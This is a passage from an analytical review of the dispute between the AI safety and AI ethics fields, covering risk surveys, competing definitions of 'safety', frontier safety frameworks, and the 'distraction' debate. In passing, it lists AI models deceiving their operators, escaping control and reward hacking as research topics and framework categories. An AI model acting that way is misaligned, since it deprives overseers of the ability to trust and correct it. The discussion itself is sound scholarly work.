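More recent work treats catastrophe as an ordinary topic for expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the threshold is far short of extinction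 and a financial shock could meet it. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10 percent. They included dangerous capabilities, which AI safety researchers study, as well as inequality and unemployment, which people more often associate with AI ethics.

In September 2026 Christiano, whose 2016 paper had advised against dwelling on extreme scenarios, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) opened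 by observing that the question of extinction had moved from the margins to mainstream debate. The study put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their answers are poor evidence about the risk, but few people would have run such a study on a disreputable subject.

Those who still place catastrophic risk outside science are mainly AI ethicists and social scientists, along with some machine learning researchers such as van Erven. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, told Hendrix in 2024 that money was drawing scientists into an ideology "ungrounded in science". Ahmed called the subject a "fully speculative space" and wanted policymakers to focus on problems whose solutions they could test.

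Other critics now dispute the scenarios in detail. Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines forecasts in which people gradually lose control of their economy, culture and government to AI. Jedlička considers these forecasts unlikely to unfold as written because they assume society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and proposes adding protest, political conflict and differences between countries to the models.

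## How definitions sort harms into safety and ethics

Jedlička disputes forecasts of catastrophe on their merits, but people reject much research as outside their field without judging its quality. If conference organisers define AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe, they can turn away an audit of a hiring tool without finding any fault in it. The auditors can take their paper to another conference, but they will have more trouble if officials then invite only "safety experts" to advise on a law.

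### The Safety Conception

A wide enough definition of AI safety would include the auditors. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend one they call the Safety Conception, which counts research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, so a project to correct a biased hiring tool qualifies as much as a project to stop a future system from seizing power.

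Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition still leaves much of AI ethics outside AI safety. It excludes the question of whether a government may let software decide who gets a benefit, even if the software makes no mistakes. It also excludes work on justice for the victims of bad decisions, arguments that people have a right to an explanation whether or not it prevents further harm, and work on using AI to improve people's lives.

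They think many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but use a narrower definition in practice. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the definition people believe they use and the operative definition, which guides their decisions. Their evidence is mainly quotations. A 2021 research agenda by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI put its "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced systems may pose to human survival. According to the Alignment Forum, its founders created it above all because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Shazeda Ahmed's team at Princeton, who studied the safety community from outside, also described its members as people who want to prevent catastrophic long-term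 events.

The quotations show how prominent people described the field. But an operative definition depends on what people do, and self-descriptions are only indirect evidence of that. The papers reviewers accept and the projects funders pay for would be better evidence. The examples of people endorsing the wide definition are also weaker than they look. One of them, the 2016 paper on accidents, leaves out deliberate misuse of a working system, so even some of the definitions researchers stated openly were narrower than the Safety Conception.

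### Choosing a definition by its effects

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't argue that the term has always had the wide meaning. By their two tests, a good definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help reduce the harm AI does.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to how varied the field already is. Safety researchers write philosophical arguments about whether almost any intelligent agent would seek power, and they also write software that flags unusual inputs. A shared aim of reducing harm explains why both belong better than a focus on catastrophe does, because much of the technical work concerns present systems and applies to harms of any size. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which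 is that its training text contained such material. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject defining AI safety by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude the philosophical arguments.

For their second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first would prevent the most harm, they conclude, because the other two would automatically pass over useful projects and ignore experts who could help.

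They add two practical objections to defining AI safety in terms of catastrophe. First, researchers can only experiment on existing systems, so to count as safety researchers they must argue that their results will carry over to future ones. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the team already worried about catastrophe would think to add that argument. Second, a company could advertise its concern for safety while resisting effective rules.

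In comparing the three communities, Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume much of what they set out to prove. They stipulate that the first community ranks projects by merit, but a wide definition only determines which projects may compete, not how well they are judged. Other harms can also still be studied when the safety field is narrow, if another field has the money and access to study them. Their argument is much stronger where the label brings privileges, as when ministers consult only "AI safety" experts.

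### The case for a narrow field

One reason to define AI safety narrowly is to keep the field focused. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared AI safety with the US workplace safety agency. The agency protects workers from physical harm, and Albergotti asked readers to imagine it also having to prevent discrimination and look after people who lose their jobs. Researchers in a field that covered every harm would struggle to set priorities or to tell when they had succeeded.

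The methods differ too. An auditor can count a hiring tool's errors for each racial group because the tool has already made thousands of decisions. Someone studying whether a model could help start an epidemic has to estimate the chance of an event that nobody can allow to happen even once. The two projects need different evidence and probably different reviewers. Fearnley and Habli accept that some separation between fields helps people match methods to problems and assign responsibility. They also cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers pass off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A vague definition makes this easier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use nearly the same word for the opposite worry, that a narrow definition lets companies talk about distant dangers and avoid rules.

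The third reason is neglect. Few people campaign about a danger that has no victims yet, and reviewers in an open competition may well prefer projects whose results they can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A single ranking could therefore end up favouring present harms even if future ones mattered more.

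They answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks work by merit will still put it first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. Otherwise, the narrow definition was making people less safe. They suspect that work on catastrophe doesn't prevent more harm, but they offer no estimate.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers being able to compare a harm they can measure with one that has never happened, and the two communities disagree about whether that is possible. A wide field could protect uncertain work in other ways, such as a specialist panel or a reserved share of the budget. Focus and method are good reasons to have specialist teams and meetings of this kind, but poor reasons to give one specialty sole use of the word "safety" or sole access to ministers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and want AI companies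 to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### The scope of the international report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cover eight risks under three headings:

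- **Malicious use:** crime using AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After a consultation, the writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They said that scientific understanding is most limited there, so policymakers most need a careful review, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, would look at the broader effects.

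The new scope covers more than catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues kept job losses, blackmail with fake sexual images, and companion chatbots whose heavy users may become lonelier. Their stated rule doesn't fully explain these choices. They kept AI-generated media even though they acknowledge that evidence about its harm is now robust, and they left out bias even though a new model can be biased in ways that nobody has measured. The second reason is stronger, provided the UN panel covers its share. Even so, a minister who reads only the document with "safety" in its title will find no chapter on discrimination.

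### Which harms can stop a release

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Its list of harms matters because some of the safeguards are drastic. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in late 2025, OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reached its "critical" level until stronger protections were in place, and Meta committed to not releasing a model it rated "high" risk.

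Bengio and colleagues describe the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which can include automating AI research or escaping control. In 2025 several developers added sections on manipulation or misalignment. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual images get less attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes these documents as policies on catastrophic risk and notes that legislation now refers to them, so a company's choice of categories can carry over into law.

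A company may still act on a harm that its framework omits. Developers publish acceptable-use rules, filter their models' outputs and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures control how people use a model, but they don't normally commit the company to holding it back.

Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?* that most frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are the chip-maker NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, singles out the same two companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* for not focusing solely on catastrophic risk. Both companies' documents do cover discrimination, though NVIDIA promises less than Silva and Oduro suggest.

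*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's framework, which took effect in August 2025, lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards of frontier models, beside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. NVIDIA gives each model a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and every model that scores 5 needs the approval of an independent committee. Signs of discrimination do not trigger the review, contrary to Silva and Oduro's claim that discrimination leads to mandatory review by an ethics committee. NVIDIA also said that it was not developing any frontier models at the time.

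NVIDIA's formula for comparing hazards may further disadvantage discrimination. It multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and how hard the harm is to detect or predict, up to a maximum of 64. Severity depends partly on how suddenly the harm arrives. A permanent harm that would score 64 if it struck at once scores only 40 if it builds up gradually, as discrimination often does over many small decisions. NVIDIA's general principles, *Trustworthy AI*, list nondiscrimination separately from "Safety and Security". So the company treats discrimination as a frontier hazard but doesn't class it as a safety problem.

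Cohere gives discrimination a more central place. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) divides risks into malicious use and harmful results of ordinary use. For a model that summarises CVs for hiring managers, Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It expects malware and child sexual abuse material to be unlikely in a business setting, though at least as severe. In a June 2025 post on AI safety, Cohere derived the field's main themes from the principles of fairness and discrimination.

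Cohere chose the risks on this list using a rule that tends to exclude catastrophic ones. When it introduced the framework, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on those that are "known, measured, or observable". Much of the research on loss of control would fail that test regardless of its merits. The rule also suits Cohere's business, since its customers may have legal duties not to discriminate when they hire.

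The long history of research on discrimination therefore has opposite effects in the two documents. Cohere cites the "large body of research" as its reason for rating discrimination likely. Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on the subjects researchers know least about, and left bias to others.

### How "safety" outgrew engineering

Engineers had a settled meaning for "safety" long before either AI community adopted the word. Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, start from the common safety engineering definition that a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the acceptable level varies between industries. International standards for electronic control systems and for cars rely on this idea.

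Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual broadening of what words about harm mean. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. Its meaning spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as bullying among adults at work or through online messages, and vertically, to milder cases such as a single unintended slight.

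The meaning of "safety" has expanded in two directions. Horizontally, it now covers systemic injustice, such as biased lending decisions or damage to democracy, as well as existential risk. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped from injury and trauma to anxiety, loneliness and low mood. Fearnley and Habli attribute this mostly to the technology, because a chatbot, unlike a braking system, can talk to millions of people and adapt to each of them.

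On this account, neither the AI safety community nor the AI ethics community can claim the engineers' meaning of "safety" as its own. If an AI safety researcher says that bias is not really a safety problem, an engineer could say the same about superintelligence. This comparison is a little unfair to existential risk, because engineers treat death as the central case of harm. Existential risk research is new in that it assesses machines nobody has built and counts humanity's loss of control over its future as a harm.

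Fearnley and Habli support their history with quotations from researchers, institutes and regulators, but they did not measure how usage changed over time. Their result also depends on where the history starts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If the history starts there, existential risk was part of the original meaning and bias was added later.

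In their view, the wider meaning of "safety" makes assessors more likely to look beyond the model to the people and institutions using it, and to notice how one risk makes another worse. They think it could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safety" can mean many things, a developer has to state which harms the argument covers and whom it protects.

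The losses are internal quarrels, an overloaded field and a blurred concept. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Some people who work on safe and responsible AI also object to sharing a name with longtermists. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the gains outweigh the losses, and most of the effects they list are plausible but unmeasured. The second gain is the most doubtful, because a developer can just as easily use a vague word to avoid naming the harms it has ignored.

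Vagueness also lets different communities work together on AI safety, which Wang calls a "boundary object" because they can share the idea without agreeing on what it means. People concerned with civil rights and people concerned with bioweapons could both support a policy on "safe AI", though they might disagree once someone had to write down what it required.

### Four studies under four definitions

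The table applies four of these definitions to four imaginary studies. All four examine general-purpose models, and their authors all hope to reduce harm. The verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Study | Safety Conception | International report, 2026 | Most frontier safety frameworks | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of racial error rates in a model that screens job applicants | Inside | Outside; the writers dropped bias after 2025 | Outside, except at NVIDIA and Cohere | Outside; a lost job is not an injury |
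| Test of whether a model helps users make a pathogen | Inside | Inside, as malicious use | Inside; a standard trigger | Inside by type of harm, though engineers often treat deliberate attacks as security |
| Study of a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Inside | Probably inside, as misleading advice or an effect of companion apps | Outside; no standard category | Inside; injury and death are core harms |
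| Test of whether a model deceives its operators | Inside | Inside, under loss of control | Inside where the company lists misalignment or loss of control, as Google, xAI and Naver do | Unclear until someone names a use and a resulting injury or loss |

Only the pathogen test counts as safety research under all four definitions. The audit counts under the Safety Conception but not under the other three, apart from the two exceptional companies. A researcher could therefore stop being a safety researcher by moving to another institution, even while doing the same work.

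Engineers would accept the self-harm study as safety research most readily, because people may die, but most companies' frameworks have no category for self-harm. If the study measured only whether users felt sad, it would also fall below the engineers' traditional threshold. Several companies' frameworks do include deception, but an engineer would first want to know what the model was controlling and who could get hurt.

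The auditors could also change some of these verdicts by changing the setting or the description. If the same model sorted hospital patients instead of job applicants, its errors could injure people and an engineer would have to count them. Unequal error rates might fit under "malfunctions" in the international report if the auditors described them as a reliability problem. Drexler's supporters made a similar change when they stopped saying "nanotechnology" to scientists and officials. Such changes are easiest for people who already know what a particular reviewer or funder means by safety. But auditors who think the model's main fault is that it is unjust would have to leave that out.

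## How each side argues that the other's risks do not belong

A narrow definition can keep a study out of a field without anyone arguing against it. Many people in AI also argue openly that the other side's subject deserves less money and attention than it gets. Critics of work on catastrophic risk call it speculative, say it distracts from present harm, trace it to a suspect ideology, or accuse it of serving large companies. Critics of AI ethics say that the harms it studies are small compared with extinction, that its recommendations are too vague to implement, or that its researchers underestimate what AI can do.

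Some of these arguments are ordinary criticism and some are boundary work. The working test helps tell them apart by checking whether the critic rejects a claim or a whole kind of work, and whether they hold their own side to the same standard.

### Speculation and the low bar

In June 2023, shortly after the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such criticism, quotes the editorial's contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "serious discussion about actual risks". A *Washington Post* article a week later called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

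No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so nobody can count past cases or check which precautions worked. That is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities. The usual answer, summed up in the title of *Big bang, low bar*, is that the bigger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Governments pay astronomers to search for large asteroids, although none has destroyed a city in recorded history. But astronomers can estimate from craters how often large asteroids strike, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record.

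A standard that accepts any probability, however small, can also admit too much, because anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can claim the whole research budget. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, recalled first hearing such an argument more than ten years earlier. Someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that preventing a superintelligence from destroying humanity was the most important work of all, and that even a minute chance of it was enough because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous.

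People who argue that a catastrophic risk deserves attention should give some evidence that it is more than conceivable. Surveys of AI researchers and experiments on reward hacking provide some, but neither establishes how likely a catastrophe is.

Comparing a community to a religion is boundary work because no result would answer it, unlike criticism that asks for a mechanism or a base rate, which a researcher can try to supply. Critics also apply the charge of speculation unevenly, since they rarely make it against forecasts of how automation will change jobs over several decades, which are speculative too.

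### Distraction as an empirical claim

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a charge they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters uses up talent, funding and attention that could help people whom AI systems already harm, many of them in marginalised groups. Justice for these people, on this view, has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

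*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term risks the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, so following their advice would have done little for people harmed by biased software.

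Whether attention to extinction draws attention away from bias is a question of fact. It could, but it could also draw attention away from something unrelated to AI, or make people more worried about AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public with three preregistered survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific, balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice:

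- **Study 1** (1 February 2024): 3,000 people in the United States
- **Study 2** (21 May 2024): 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain
- **Study 3** (13 June 2024): 4,800 people in the United States

One group in each study read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

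Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing", each outcome. They realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

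The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are P values adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
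| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks would have fallen, but only one rating did. The perceived impact of immediate risks dropped by 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment, but it rose slightly in Study 3. The Study 3 result is probably more reliable, because that study had more participants and each of them rated every statement rather than one of each kind. People in Study 3 also thought immediate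 risks were more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines that people read once. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them, while a grant committee with a fixed budget has to choose which research to fund.

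### Money, experts and officials

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, draws the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention, because the result doesn't measure them. Evidence on these institutional effects is patchy. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

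Funders kept supporting work on present harms after warnings that AI could cause human extinction made headlines in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But some of these funders already cared about the subject, and nobody knows how much they would have given without the extinction warnings.

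Research on ethics also kept growing. In Silva and Oduro's count of papers at ten leading AI conferences, the two largest ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, slightly faster growth than for the ten conferences together. Ethics research could still have lost influence, which these counts do not measure.

The evidence on political attention is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the wider harms, and the international safety report dropped bias for much the same reason. This division of labour is sensible if those other processes have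 comparable money and access to ministers, but otherwise it pushes the wider harms aside.

Expert time is the hardest resource to measure and may be the scarcest, because a researcher who takes a job on one subject is not available for the other. Gebru told Truthdig that people worried about superintelligence had once been a fringe she could avoid. They had since moved to the forefront of AI funding, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". Her account alone doesn't show how many researchers have changed subject.

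So the distraction claim looks wrong about public concern but plausible about some official agendas. People who campaign about extinction risk may also have a reason to publicise present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

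### The argument from ideology

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the origins of the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most tasks. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Torres's account, the movements' members look forward to people becoming digital, living indefinitely and settling space.

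Torres told Truthdig that early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children, and that some of them also developed transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond humanity. In Torres's account, genetic engineering gave this project new methods from the 1970s, and the prospect of nanotechnology and AI later added more.

Torres connects the seven movements through people and institutions. Nick Bostrom, for instance, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the main effective altruism organisation.

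In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute DAIR, Gebru and Torres conclude that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement, and that the language of "safety" helps its members evade accountability. Silva and Oduro build on this, arguing that the safety community's neglect of racism is no accident.

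Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the seven beliefs as only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. Even a close connection would not show that the warnings about AI are false. Researchers now use the statistics of correlation to detect discrimination, although Francis Galton, who developed them, also coined the word "eugenics". Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning also predates most of the seven movements.

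Torres also gives a reason to doubt that ideology determines how dangerous people think AGI is. Torres says the movement includes both "doomers" and accelerationists, who share an ideology and want much the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

Rejecting a forecast because of its origins is therefore boundary work, and it resembles Einstein and Eddington's suspicion of Lemaître's religion. But two parts of the argument still hold, one of which concerns values. A government can't use a forecast of extinction risk alone, even a correct one, to rank that risk against other harms, because the ranking depends partly on how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. Critics can reasonably ask who chose those weights.

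Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. They say engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. This argument has nothing to do with eugenics, and a safety researcher could accept it as a reason to slow down.

### Rules that large companies can afford

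Talk of extinction might help AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful and by encouraging rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Hoes and Gilardi cite the AI ethicists Alex Hanna and Emily Bender for the view that the existential risk narrative serves the industry's interests.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, renewed the complaint about rules in response to a plan that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed on 30 November 2026. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI laboratories and government power to block training or releases. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He said the costs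 were fixed, so a large company with a single family of models could absorb them, but the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

This criticizes a specific policy rather than arguing that the danger is imaginary, and economists could check it by estimating who would pay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to a system of official approval. But he dismissed the wider alarm, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that it was "becoming a panic".

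Liability works poorly for the worst cases, because no court can award damages after human extinction. Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify, since these may have few safeguards left. Amodei said that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. This is the company's own account, and delay can sometimes be good business, but the company would not need to delay if it were only advertising.

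Ethicists and Sacks make similar accusations about motive, but many ethicists want stricter rules for products already in use, while Sacks wants to avoid an approval regime. Companies don't always benefit from alarm. In the nanotechnology case, a trade association lobbied against an official study of the most radical proposal.

### Bias beside extinction

Silva and Oduro quote two remarks from 2023 to show how prominent people in AI safety rank harms. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that extinction was not in the very distant future and that once it happened "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks of language models that Gebru had described in a paper. He considered digital intelligence replacing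 humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

Both men were comparing the size of harms, and neither said that research on discrimination is bad research. But a funder also needs to know how much harm the next grant would prevent, and the same money may do more good by fixing a hiring tool than by barely changing the chance of extinction. Tegmark's reasoning would also apply to cancer, which would no longer matter after extinction either, but that is no reason to stop treating it.

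Silva and Oduro object to the ranking itself. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people, which was used to justify slavery and colonialism, has already been catastrophic.

The two kinds of harm may also be connected. Hoes and Gilardi cite a paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that distinguishes decisive existential risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* similarly said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". If that is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk that worries Tegmark and Hinton.

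### Vague advice and underrated machines

Roytburg and Miller call the complaint about vagueness the Scoping Argument. An engineer who receives a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in a model's design or training. Silva and Oduro, who are sympathetic to AI ethics, concede that some of its work has been ineffective because researchers misunderstood how social factors shape a technology or how the technology works in practice.

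Ethics research has also produced methods engineers can use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to tests for bias, datasheets that document training data, and model cards that describe what a model is for (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026). Ethics researchers have also studied the mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Some ethics recommendations are not meant for engineers. A right to appeal against an automated decision, for example, is precise enough to write into law, and a company can honour it without changing the model. Safety research also has vague goals. An engineer learns no more from "align AI with human values" than from "make it fair" until someone specifies whose values and how to measure them. Calling a particular recommendation vague is criticism, but it would become boundary work if someone used it to keep ethicists off technical panels.

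The charge that AI ethics underrates AI is strongest against the field's sharpest AI sceptics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was marketing from the start, when John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Even if she is right about the term, the systems it covers could have any level of ability, because a chess program and a chatbot can be unrelated technologies and both be powerful.

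In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call AI systems "synthetic text extruding machines". That description understates what they can do. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though it needs an impractical amount of computing power.

Most of AI ethics doesn't depend on AI being weak. A more accurate face-recognition system is a better tool for surveillance, and a more persuasive chatbot can do more damage to a vulnerable user. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat the phrase "AI capability deniers" as an oversimplification, but they cite ethics researchers who argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. This claim is about products in use, so researchers can check it again as the products improve.

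### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort responses to the conflict into four modes, which differ in how directly people engage with the other field and how far they combine its ideas with their own.

| Mode | What people do | What it is good for | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Brings out differences over evidence, and over whose voice counts | Personal attacks and crude versions of the other side's views |
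| Disengagement | Stay out of the dispute and concentrate on their own work | Keeps attention on concrete goals and protects funding from political quarrels | Caricatures go uncorrected |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and committees but keep separate agendas | Builds broad coalitions that can present a united front to regulators | Neglects problems that belong to both fields; each reinvents the other's methods |
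| Critical bridging | Map their disagreements and work together where they can | Produces joint tests, standards and policy proposals | Compromise may weaken a policy or hide a real conflict of values |

They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but they also count papers that never mention the other field. By that measure, more than 95 percent of the papers are disengaged. A researcher who studies how robots handle unfamiliar terrain may have no reason to discuss discrimination, so leaving it out is not a refusal to deal with the dispute.

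In their discussion of confrontation, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2025 work by Kasirzadeh on boundary work. Their examples are disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status, and which problems deserve funding. They think confrontation at its best exposes this policing of boundaries. That fairly describes Gebru and Torres's questions about money and values, though Gebru and Torres also police a boundary when they judge a field by its origins. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also credit the 2025 work with placing today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum, along which power becomes more unequal and people lose the ability to act for themselves.

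They favour critical bridging, but only for research problems. They leave open whether the two communities or their philosophies can or should come together, and accept that confrontation may work better where a compromise would weaken regulation. One of their examples shows why some problems need both fields. Researchers found that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models could bias the models against marginalised groups. A team would have called the safeguard a success if it had measured only toxicity, and might have removed it if it had measured only bias.

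### Positions outside both camps

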